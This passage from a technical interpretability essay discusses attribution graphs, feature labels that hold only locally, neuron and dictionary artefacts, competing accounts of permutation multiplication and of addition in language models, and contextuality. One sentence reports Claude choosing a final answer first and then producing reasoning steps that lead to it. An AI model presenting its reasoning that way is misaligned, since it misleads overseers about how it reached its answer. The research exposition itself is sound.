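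Researchers group features by hand into "supernodes" because even a pruned attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes. On a prompt asking for the acronym of the National Digital Analytics Group, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. On a prompt about capitalisation, the same grouping could hide an important difference. Another supernode, "Michael Jordan and other celebrities", includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. The feature may belong in that group for a question about Jordan's sport, but the group's name would describe it poorly elsewhere. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents a clustering technique that reduces the manual work, but an automatic grouping can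 still suit only one prompt.

### From one prompt to others

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe their case studies in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* as "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate more widely but say they can't guarantee it. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published some of those successes. In the companion paper, Ameisen and colleagues say their long-term goal is to find units and connections that are valid everywhere, but that so far they have produced only a "locally valid attribution graph".

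Some of Lindsey and colleagues' experiments test whether a feature keeps its role on another prompt. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin", and their graph for this prompt contains a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and the answer. They made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found a group of California features in the corresponding place. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

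This is good evidence that the California features do the same job on both prompts, but it is weaker evidence about prompts that don't ask for a capital. Even with the question unchanged, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate some replacement features more strongly when those features represented places that aren't US states, and they suggest that those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

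Lindsey and colleagues' study of rhyming couplets includes a feature whose name needs more qualification. The feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, so "green" is a reasonable label. But in a poem it can also be active at the end of the first line, before the model has started the second, where it represents a possible final word for the second line. The researchers took this feature from one poem and activated it in another while suppressing the features for the planned rhymes "rabbit" and "habit". This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. Someone who steered only at other tokens would have concluded that the feature had no influence on the rhyme.

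### Combining graphs across prompts

If graphs for single prompts are only locally valid, one could try to average them or look for what they share. Ameisen and colleagues began with the connections that don't depend on attention. For features i and j, the direct weight V(i,j) measures how well what i writes matches what j reads. The difficulty is that millions of features share one residual stream, so features that are never active together can have large weights between them by accident. To remove these accidental connections, they multiply each weight by a factor based on how the features behave on real text:

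V′(i,j) = V(i,j) · E[a(i)a(j)] / E[a(j)]

E is the average over many tokens, and the fraction is the typical activation of i when j is active. If V is 5 but the features are never active together, V′ is 0. If V is 0.2 and i typically has an activation of 3 when j is active, V′ is 0.6.

The correction made the strongest connections easier to interpret, but it also removes some real ones. In Haiku, features for familiar people and topics switch off "can't answer" features. If a familiar-name feature always switched off a "can't answer" feature, the two would never be active at the same time, and V′ would be 0 even though this connection determines whether the model attempts an answer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the method handles inhibition badly, and they found most global connections hard to understand outside narrow domains such as addition.

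*Circuit-Diff* (2026) instead combines graphs for several phrasings of one fact. Its method adds up a feature's scores over all the tokens in each prompt, divides by that prompt's median, and combines the results with a power mean:

M(i) = ((1/m) Σₚ Φᵢ(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Which features are listed for a fact depends on whether recurrence across phrasings or strength counts for more. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Both average 1. A power mean with exponent ρ = ½, which the paper calls "breadth", gives them 1 and 0.25, so the feature that recurs ranks higher. With ρ = 2, called "peak", they get 1 and 2, and the order reverses.

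The method also discards any feature that moves in opposite directions on different phrasings. This reduces noise but removes the features whose role may depend on the phrasing, so the remaining list isn't evidence that roles are stable.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses a graph for each prompt to trace how a model builds up the information that a probe reads, such as whether a text is toxic. Across 100 prompts per concept, the graphs differed at the periphery but shared a core of features, most clearly for toxicity and sentiment and less so for reasoning. The core consists of the features that best predict the probe's output, and the paper compares how often they recur with how often randomly chosen features do. A feature that appears in only one or two graphs can't predict much across 100 prompts, so good predictors should recur more often than random features. The comparison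 therefore probably exaggerates how surprising the overlap is. The overlap also shows only that the same features are present, and their effects may still differ between prompts.

### A name that holds on only one dataset

Researchers found this problem before attribution graphs existed. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied single neurons in BERT, an older language model from Google. They fed it sentences from several datasets and read the ten that most activated each neuron in the final layer.

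The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly had a different pattern in each dataset. Among questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events such as a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Someone who used only one of these datasets would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron responds to.

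Two annotators looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most activated each neuron, and in sets of randomly chosen sentences for comparison. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the randomly chosen sets. But both also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons with no expected meaning. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

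Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that a direction in BERT can seem to mean different things in different datasets partly because of how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to come from the same small cluster and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest cluster differs from one dataset to another. A pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the direction itself stands for anything.

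Not all of these patterns conflict, though. "Top ten" is relative to a dataset, and the ten highest activations in two datasets had overlapping ranges in only 38% of comparisons. In the rest, every top-ten sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. The pattern found in the dataset with weaker activations could then be just the closest match to the other pattern in that dataset. Reporting activations on a common scale would make this visible.

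Some directions did keep part of their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. They found such a trend for 27% of neuron and word pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, but only 5.9% of pairs had a trend in the same direction in both. That is roughly twice the 3% or so expected if the datasets were unrelated, but most trends were specific to one dataset.

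### Splitting and absorption

Learned feature dictionaries reduce this problem. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, which used language models as judges, transcoder features were much easier to interpret than neurons. But a dictionary can also split up a concept so that a feature's name suggests something broader than the feature covers.

In feature splitting, several narrow features replace one broad one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. The graphs for the twelve prompts could therefore all contain a box labelled "say 'during'" even though no single feature appeared in all of them.

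In feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some of the inputs where the general one should be active. The standard example is a feature for US cities that is active on every city except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. The training objective encourages this because it penalises activity. In the transcoder, the penalty for an active feature is proportional to tanh(c·‖W‖·a), where a is the activation, ‖W‖ is the length of the vector the feature writes, and c is a constant. Suppose the output for New York is the sum of a "US city" vector and a "New York" vector, each of length 1 and at right angles, and a and c are both 1. Two separate features have a total penalty of 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. One feature that writes both vectors has length √2 and a penalty of tanh(√2) = 0.89. The single feature produces the same output with a smaller penalty, so training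 tends to leave the "US city" feature off for New York.

The graph for a prompt about Chicago has a "US city" feature, and the graph for a prompt about New York doesn't. This difference could come entirely from the dictionary. Before concluding that the network handles the two cities differently, researchers should check whether the New York feature writes the same "US city" information.

Changing the dictionary can also change the graph for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with an older kind that has a separate dictionary for each layer. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version produced a path in which seven Copenhagen features activated one another in turn. The cross-layer version reduced the path to features in layer 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every per-layer dictionary can learn a persistent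 feature again, so part of the seven-feature path may be duplication. But Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers, which the shorter graph can't show. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate.

### Evidence for a common vocabulary

Some representations may keep their meaning across very different tasks. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue that models have a set of representations with unusually wide uses. A model can report their contents in words, activate them when instructed to, and use them in intermediate reasoning steps and many kinds of later computation. Gurnee and colleagues compare this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout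 the brain.

According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a summary of the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, the lens measures an activation's causal effect on later outputs, averaged over many contexts. This links internal activity to words that the model is "poised to verbalize".

As with edge scores, an average can hide opposite effects. Suppose a direction promotes the word "river" with strength 3 in half of all contexts and suppresses it with strength 1 in the other half. On average it promotes "river" with strength 1, so it would seem to stand for "river" in both halves. The claim that many later computations use the same representations is better evidence, because it concerns what the network does with them. However, researchers would need to test the effect separately in each context to support a shared name.

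The claim also covers only part of the network. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the representations lie within a band of intermediate layers. Gurnee and colleagues also say that most processing takes place outside the workspace. Even if the middle layers share a common vocabulary, the meaning of features elsewhere could still depend on context.

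### Measuring how local descriptions fit together

Instead of assuming one dictionary for all contexts, researchers could describe each context separately and then measure how well neighbouring descriptions match. Javidnia (2026), in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, tried this on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct:

1. Record about 200,000 activations from layer 16 on encyclopaedia articles, web text and code. Sort them into 128 clusters of similar activations, which serve as the contexts.
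2. In each cluster, use principal component analysis to find the 32 directions along which its activations vary most. These directions are the cluster's local basis, and every activation gets 32 coordinates in it.
3. Link each cluster to its nearest neighbours. For each linked pair, collect the activations on the border, meaning those whose two nearest cluster centres are the centres of that pair.
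4. Fit a linear map that predicts an activation's coordinates in the second cluster from its coordinates in the first. Take the nearest map that only rotates or reflects, and call it Q.
5. Calculate another such map, P, from the angles between the two bases, without using the border activations.

The mismatch score for a link compares the two maps:

mismatch = ‖Q − P‖ / (2√k)

Here k is 32, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The score is 0 if the maps are identical and 1 if they are exact opposites. For the loop score, Javidnia multiplies Q by the inverse of P, which leaves a "leftover" rotation for each link. If the maps agree, the leftover changes nothing. He then takes a chain of links that returns to its starting cluster, multiplies the leftovers to get h, and compares h with the identity I, which leaves every coordinate as it was:

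loop defect = ‖h − I‖ / √(2k)

Javidnia repeated the measurement with random directions in place of each cluster's 32. The last column below follows from the formulas and gives the score for completely unrelated rotations:

| Average score | Llama | Random bases | Unrelated rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 0.20 | 0.64 | about 0.71 |
| Loop defect | 0.55 | 1.00 | about 1.00 |

A mismatch is easier to picture as an angle. If two maps have a mismatch score of D, the average cosine between where they send the same axis is 1 − 2D². A score of 0.20 gives 0.92, the cosine of about 23 degrees, so the two maps mostly agree. For the loop defect, the formula is 1 − D², so a defect of 0.55 gives 0.70, the cosine of about 46 degrees.

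Javidnia takes the random control as evidence that the scores depend on the model's learned geometry, which seems right. But the control also shows that neighbouring clusters in Llama fit together far better than arbitrary ones would. We can't judge from it whether 0.20 is high for a network whose features keep their meaning. That would need a control where we know the meaning stays the same, such as artificial activations built from one fixed dictionary.

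A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a feature's meaning has changed, because both maps only translate between sets of coordinates. If every border activation lay entirely within the first cluster's 32 directions, Q and P would be practically identical. They differ when the 32 coordinates correlate with something in the activation's other 3,040 dimensions, which the first basis leaves out, so a single dictionary could describe both clusters perfectly and still produce a mismatch. Conversely, if one direction promoted "river" in texts about geography and "loan" in texts about money, its coordinates could match perfectly across the border even though its effect changed.

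The clusters also differ from contexts in the ordinary sense. Javidnia sorted the activations of individual tokens, so two words in one sentence can belong to different clusters. The loops cover only the largest connected group, which contains 90 of the 128 clusters.

The loop defect seems to add little information beyond the mismatch on individual links. If the mismatches on different links are unrelated, the links' average cosines roughly multiply. With an average cosine of 0.92 per link, a loop of four links would have a cosine of 0.72 and a defect of 0.53, and a loop of five would have a defect of 0.58. The reported defect of 0.55 could come from small mismatches adding up. Unreliable estimates also contribute. When Javidnia kept only the links whose maps were better determined, the average defect fell to 0.46, though only 17 of the 84 loops remained.

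A more basic problem is that the loop calculation multiplies leftovers from different clusters as if they shared coordinates, although each leftover uses the coordinates of the cluster where its link starts. Principal component analysis doesn't determine which way along an axis is positive, so the loop defect can change even when the network doesn't. In a simplified case with two coordinates, suppose one leftover is a rotation of +30 degrees, another is −30 degrees, and the rest are zero. The loop defect is 0. Reversing one axis in the cluster where the second link starts turns −30 into +30, so the total becomes 60 degrees and the defect becomes 0.71. Multiplying the maps Q themselves around the loop would avoid this.

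The average defect was otherwise stable. It stayed between 0.54 and 0.56 when Javidnia repeated the later steps with five random seeds, and it was 0.69 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.55 in Gemma 2 2B. The figure is reproducible, but an average over dozens of loops could be stable even if each loop's score depended on arbitrary signs. Javidnia says any conclusion about mismatch depends on the choice of P, and lists tests on actual tasks as future work.

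In the workshop paper *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, Grant and Wang (2026) come closer to measuring meaning because they compare paraphrases, which keep the content fixed while the wording changes. They separate directions in activation space that stay stable across paraphrases from those that vary most. In five models, 20 stable dimensions were enough to retrieve facts with 60% to 68% accuracy. But the varying directions affected the output 3.5 to 26.5 times as much as control directions with the same variance, so they weren't just noise. Two graphs for paraphrases of one question may therefore differ because the network processes the paraphrases differently, even if the dictionary is perfect. A direction that stays stable across paraphrases could also still change its role in another task, which paraphrases of the same sentence can't test.

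## Two disputes over how networks do arithmetic

Two disputes show that disagreements between partial explanations are hard to settle even in arithmetic, where it should be easiest because researchers know the correct answers and can often test every input. In the first, two teams trained the same kind of small network, found related patterns in its weights, and described different algorithms. In the second, three teams explained how language models add whole numbers, but they didn't all study the same models.

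### Multiplying permutations

A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The six ways of rearranging three objects, called permutations, form a group called S₃. The label 213 denotes the permutation that sends position 1 to 2, sends 2 to 1 and leaves 3 alone. Multiplying permutations x and y, written xy, means applying y and then x. If x is 213 and y is 132, then xy sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, so xy is 231. The order matters, since yx is 312.

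The networks in the dispute learned to multiply permutations of five objects. This group, S₅, has 120 members, so there are only 14,400 possible questions. Each network has a single hidden layer, usually of 128 neurons. A neuron computes

h = ReLU[l(x) + r(y)]

where l(x) and r(y) are numbers learned for each permutation, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The neuron then adds h · u(z) to the logit of each possible answer z. The dispute is about what the learned numbers l, r and u mean.

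### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(x) to every permutation x so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). For S₃, imagine the three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each permutation then rotates or reflects the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix can describe. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

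1. Look up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply them in the hidden layer to get ρ(xy).
3. For each possible answer z, compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ undoes z.

If z is correct, the last multiplication gives the identity matrix, which has a trace of 2. The matrix for rotating the triangle by a third of a turn has a trace of −1, and the matrix for reflecting it has a trace of 0, so the correct answer always scores highest.

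S₅ has seven irreducible representations, meaning ones that don't split into smaller ones. In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues examined, nearly all the input weights came from two of them. One is the sign representation, which records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other is the four-dimensional "standard" representation, the counterpart of the triangle. The traces of these two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the hidden activity that matched the standard matrix of the product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 that would result from giving all 120 answers equal probability.

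Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks with the same architecture on S₅ and concluded instead that neurons test whether the product belongs to a coset. The simplest cosets are sets such as "all permutations that send 1 to 3".

The product xy sends 1 to 3 exactly when y sends 1 to some position and x sends that position to 3. Suppose a neuron assigns the values 2, 0 and −2 to positions 1, 2 and 3. Its l(x) is the value of the position that x sends to 3, and its r(y) is minus the value of the position that y sends 1 to. Then l(x) and r(y) sum to zero exactly when the product sends 1 to 3.

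With x = 213 and y = 132, both numbers are −2. Their sum is −4, so the product doesn't send 1 to 3. But ReLU turns −4 into 0, which is also the neuron's output when the numbers cancel. A second neuron with all the signs reversed outputs 4, which removes the ambiguity. A neuron that fires therefore rules out a coset, and its output weights lower the logits of the permutations in it. For S₅, 25 such tests are enough to identify the product.

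If this account is right, a neuron's input weights should be nearly constant within each coset of some subgroup. Stander and colleagues found that the weights were at least somewhat concentrated within cosets in over 99.2% of neurons, and barely varied within a coset in most of those. Deleting the neurons without the pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks.

### Which predictions conflicted

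The logits provide only limited evidence for choosing between the two accounts. For the triangle, the trace in step 3 equals the number of positions where xy and z agree, minus one. It is 2 if they agree at all three positions, 0 if they agree at one, and −1 if they agree at none. A network that counts shared cosets could therefore produce the same logits as one that multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues prove more generally that the number of shared cosets correlates with the trace.

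Finding matrices in the hidden layer isn't decisive either. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrix of the product from the hidden activity almost exactly, while Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation. Suppose a network only tests cosets, and has a clean test for each of the nine statements "the product sends i to j" in S₃. If we write the results in a 3×3 grid, with 1 for true and 0 for false, we get the permutation matrix of the product, so an observer could read a matrix from this network.

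The accounts do make different predictions about the weights. Under the matrix account, a neuron's input weights can be any mixture of one representation's entries, including mixtures that vary within every coset. The near-constant values are therefore evidence for the coset account. But the coset account doesn't explain why each neuron in these networks uses only one irreducible representation, since a function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several.

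Stander and colleagues also ran interventions to test their account. One replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that a neuron responds to negative sums too. The loss fell, which they argued the matrix account doesn't predict. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53, like a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups apart from the whole group and the identity, so the networks can't be using the coset algorithm. The results were nevertheless similar:

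| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also reduced the loss in both kinds of network. ReLU(t) equals (t + |t|)/2, and in the circuit that Wu and colleagues propose for S₅, the contributions from t cancel when the network adds up its neurons' outputs. Using |t| therefore roughly doubles the logits, which makes correct answers more confident. The results of these interventions could have contradicted the coset account. They were consistent with it but gave it little specific support.

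### Combining the two accounts

Wu and colleagues looked for a description that explains both patterns in the weights. They use the term ρ-set for a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange, such as the corners of the triangle. In their circuit, each neuron uses two vectors b and b′ from such a set, and all its neurons share a direction a. Apart from scaling, the weights are

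l(x) = b · ρ(x)a

r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′

u(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′

The values 2, 0 and −2 in the earlier example have this form. For a suitable length of a, they are the positions of the three corners along a line parallel to one side. Weights of this form are constant on cosets and belong to a single representation. Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that any input weights with both properties have this form. The two earlier accounts are therefore complementary for individual input weights.

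The new account also explains how the neurons work together. The circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, which makes nine for the triangle. In that case the output weight is −1 for answers that send corner b′ to corner b, and ½ for all others. A neuron fires only when the correct product doesn't send b′ to b, so it never lowers the correct answer's logit. Continuing with x = 213 and y = 132, the nine neurons give these logits:

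| Possible answer | Positions shared with 231 | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 231 (correct) | 3 | 4 |
| 213 | 1 | 1 |
| 132 | 1 | 1 |
| 321 | 1 | −2 |
| 123 | 0 | −2 |
| 312 | 0 | −2 |

An exact trace, or an exact count of shared positions, would give 213, 132 and 321 the same logit. The ρ-set circuit gives 321 a lower logit because its logits also depend on the direction a. This prediction could distinguish the circuit from both earlier algorithms.

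The matrix account is nevertheless close to the truth at the level of the whole layer. Rearranging the formula that Wu and colleagues give, the logit of z is

−tr(ρ(z)ᵀ ρ(x) M ρ(y))

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and M is a fixed matrix that depends on a and the ρ-set. If M were a negative multiple of the identity, this would be the trace from the original algorithm. So the layer does combine ρ(x) and ρ(y) much as a matrix product would, but with another matrix between them and no neuron that carries out the multiplication. The two earlier accounts differ mostly in level of description. They conflict only if one takes the claim that the hidden layer computes ρ(x)ρ(y) literally.

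The ρ-set account also explains why networks learned one of S₅'s two four-dimensional irreducible representations far more often than the other, a pattern that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest ρ-set for the more common representation has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The smallest for the other has ten, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons, which would take up most of the network.

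### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts with compact proofs, a method from earlier work that uses an explanation to guarantee a network's accuracy. A program called a verifier receives the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a level of accuracy that the network definitely reaches. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong. The method has four steps:

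1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the idealised network's correct logit exceeds its highest wrong logit.
3. Compare the weights of the two networks to work out how far apart their logits could be on each pair of inputs.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the greatest possible loss of margin. The real network must be right on all of them.

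In the S₃ example, the idealised margin is 4 − 1 = 3. If every real logit is within 1 of its idealised value, the correct logit could be 1 lower and a wrong one 1 higher. The margin would still be at least 1, so the answer is guaranteed to be correct. If the logits could differ by 2, the margin might disappear, and the verifier wouldn't count that pair. A false explanation would normally produce an idealised network far from the real one, so its guarantee would be low.

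The explanation saves work in the second step. In a ρ-set circuit, logits depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z is correct. The margin is therefore the same for every pair of inputs, and the verifier needs to run the idealised network only once. For a group with n members and a network with m neurons, checking every input takes time proportional to mn³, while the verifier's time is proportional to mn². On S₅, checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average and the verifier took 0.75 seconds, about a third as long. These figures exclude the time spent finding the explanation, which involved a fragile clustering step that the researchers ran several times for each network.

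They applied the method to 100 networks trained on S₅:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checking every input | 100% |
| Coset verifier | 0% |
| ρ-set verifier, all networks | 50.4% |
| ρ-set verifier, the 55 networks without a known mismatch | 91.7% |

The ρ-set verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. In another 45, inspection showed that the weights didn't fit the explanation, either because the direction *a* varied between neurons or because some pairs of vectors were missing. The explanation also didn't fit 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

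The coset account could still be true despite its 0%. It specifies which permutations should share a value but leaves many of the weights open, and the verifier has to assume the worst case for those. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They also found both of the earlier patterns in every network they examined, including those that the ρ-set account doesn't fit, so finding the patterns was not enough to explain how a network computes its answers.

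A high guarantee is much better evidence, because it requires the explanation to account for nearly everything that affects accuracy. But it can't distinguish between two descriptions of the same idealised weights. A verifier would return the same figure whether someone described those weights as a set of coset tests or as a matrix product with M in the middle.

### Three accounts of addition in language models

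Researchers can't write out the weights of a language model so neatly, so their accounts of how such models add are less exact. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B in most detail, along with Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" that the models answered correctly.

They found the circuit by activation patching between arithmetic prompts. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLP blocks in the middle and later layers produced the answer. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four basic operations when they fixed each component outside it at that component's average activation over arithmetic prompts. In the later MLP blocks of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high.

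Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One activates on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many separate rules each slightly raise the logits of the answers they fit. Rai and colleagues cite this finding as an example of one task with several mechanisms.

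In an invented example, a network answers 36 + 59 using three rules, one per neuron. The first neuron adds 1 to the logit of every answer from 80 to 95, the second does the same for answers from 90 to 110, and the third for answers ending in 5. Only 95 satisfies all three rules, so its logit rises by 3, while the logits of answers such as 85, 92 and 105 rise by 2. No neuron has calculated the sum, but the correct answer has the highest logit.

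In the second account, by Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation. GPT-J is among the models they studied. A helix winds around an axis, so a number has a position along the axis and an angle around it. To see how rotation can add, take one circle that repeats every 10 numbers and another that repeats every 100:

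| Number | Angle on the 10-circle | Angle on the 100-circle |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 216° | 129.6° |
| 59 | 324° | 212.4° |
| Sum of the angles, less any full turn | 180° | 342° |
| 95 | 180° | 342° |

On each circle, the model could score a possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. Adding the scores from both circles gives the correct answer, 95, a total of 1 + 1 = 2. Its neighbour 94 is 36° away on the 10-circle but only 3.6° away on the 100-circle, so it scores 0.81 + 1.00 = 1.81. The answer 85 also scores 1.81, because it has the right last digit but is 36° away on the 100-circle. Chughtai and colleagues treat this trigonometry as a special case of their matrix algorithm, because rotation matrices are representations of clock arithmetic.

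The third account, by Lindsey and colleagues, describes two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph for such sums. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit. The last-digit path can use features like the one Ameisen and colleagues found for numbers ending in 6 and 9, which for 36 + 59 indicates an answer ending in 5. If the other path estimates 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, the correct sum. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85, so this method needs an estimate within 5 of the true sum. A model that can estimate that well doesn't need a separate step to carry the one.

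The two-path account applies to sums that the model answers directly. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, which covers the same research, mentions another mathematical example, in which Claude chose the final number first and then produced steps that led to it.

### Which accounts of addition conflict

The heuristics and rotation accounts both cover GPT-J, so they can be compared directly. Much of the difference between them may be in the level of description. Suppose a neuron's activity follows the 10-circle and peaks when the answer ends in 5. Its activity would be 81% of the peak at 4 and 6, and lowest at 0. One researcher could describe this neuron as reading the circle, and another as following a rule for answers ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues match a neuron to a rule when the prompts that activate it most overlap by at least 60% with those the rule covers, so a neuron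 that followed the circle might well pass. They also accept earlier evidence for such periodic features, though they consider the features only part of the mechanism.

The accounts conflict if one treats the rules as unrelated and the other treats them as parts of a single rotation. An experimenter could test this on 36 + 59 by moving the representation of 36 half a step forward along the helix and that of 59 half a step back. The model would then be adding 36.5 and 58.5, which still makes 95. The rotation account predicts that the model's confidence in 95 stays the same, because the sum of the angles hasn't changed. Rules about whole numbers, such as "the first number is even", give no reason to expect this. Moving both numbers a full step instead would serve as a control, because it produces 37 + 58, which the model should be able to add by either method. If confidence in 95 falls at the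 half step and recovers at the full step, that would favour separate rules.

Neither of these accounts can directly contradict the one for Haiku, since different models may add differently. But the heuristics and the two paths look complementary. A rule for answers in a certain range could belong to the estimating path, and a rule for answers ending in 5 could belong to the last-digit path. To test this in Llama3-8B, researchers could remove all the neurons that respond to the answer's last digit. If the model has two separate paths, its answers should stay near 95 but often end in the wrong digit. Removing the range neurons instead should produce answers that end in 5 but are the wrong size. If either removal damaged both the size and the last digit, two paths would be a poor description of that model.

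The rotation account could also describe Haiku at a finer level, with the 10-circle supplying the last digit and the larger circle or the axis supplying the estimate. The feature for 6 and 9 makes this less certain. On the 10-circle, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 lead to the same angle, so a feature that depends only on the summed angle would respond to both. A feature that responds only to 6 and 9 looks more like an entry in a table of digit pairs, though feature splitting in the dictionary could also produce this pattern. If researchers can find the corresponding circle in Haiku, the half-step test could help distinguish a rotation from a table, because a rotation should work just as well halfway between 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, where a table has no entry.

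## When local explanations that agree in pairs fail to fit together

Suppose a network has three features, A, B and C, each either on or off. One team reports that A and B always match, a second that B and C always match, and a third that A and C always differ. Any two of these reports can be true together. For example, the first and third are both true if A and B always match and C always differs from them. But all three can't be true, because the first two imply that A and C always match.

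Comparing the reports two at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each pair has only one feature in common and both reports allow it to be on or off. We also can't tell which report is false, because dropping any one of them leaves two that are consistent.

The same pattern can occur with any number of features. In *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox*, Abramsky, Barbosa and colleagues (2015) consider n features in which each matches the next, except that the last differs from the first. Any n − 1 of these claims can be true together, but all n cannot. They connect this to a version of the liar paradox in which each sentence states that the next is true, except the last, which states that the first is false. With ten such claims, checking every group of nine would reveal no inconsistency.

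A long loop is harder to notice if the reports are only approximate. On any input, at least one of the n claims is false, so their error rates on the same inputs add up to at least 100%. With three claims, the average error rate is at least 33%, which would be easy to notice. With 100 claims, each could be right on 99% of inputs.

### Where the idea comes from

*The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality* (Abramsky and Brandenburger, 2011) developed the general theory for quantum physics. Physicists can't always make every measurement together, so they get a separate table of results for each set of measurements they can combine. The tables may match wherever they overlap and still not come from any single list of values for all the measurements.

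The three-feature example resembles a parable that the mathematician Ernst Specker published in 1960. A suitor faces three boxes and can open only two. Whichever two he opens, one contains a gem and the other is empty. Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman (2010), in *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer*, point out that anyone who could open all three would find two that both held gems or were both empty. The puzzle therefore works only if nobody can open all three.

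Tables of probabilities can also fail to fit together. In one of Abramsky and Brandenburger's examples, Alice chooses between measurements a and a′, and Bob chooses between b and b′. The results of a and b always match. Those of a′ and b differ 25% of the time, and so do those of a and b′. If all four measurements had definite results whether or not anyone made them, a′ and b′ could differ at most 25% + 0% + 25% = 50% of the time, but in the table they differ 75% of the time.

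These failures need a loop. *Vorob'ev's theorem*, which *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021) reviews, guarantees that tables of probabilities that match on their overlaps can be joined if the pattern of overlaps has no cycle. For example, with one table for A and B and another for B and C, this formula gives a joint table:

P(A, B, C) = P(A, B) · P(B, C) / P(B)

Suppose B is on for 50% of inputs, A and B are both on for 40%, and B and C are both on for 30%. The formula then gives 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 24% as the share of inputs with all three on. The true share, however, could be anywhere from 20% to 30%, so a successful join shows that the two accounts can both be true, but not how A and C are related.

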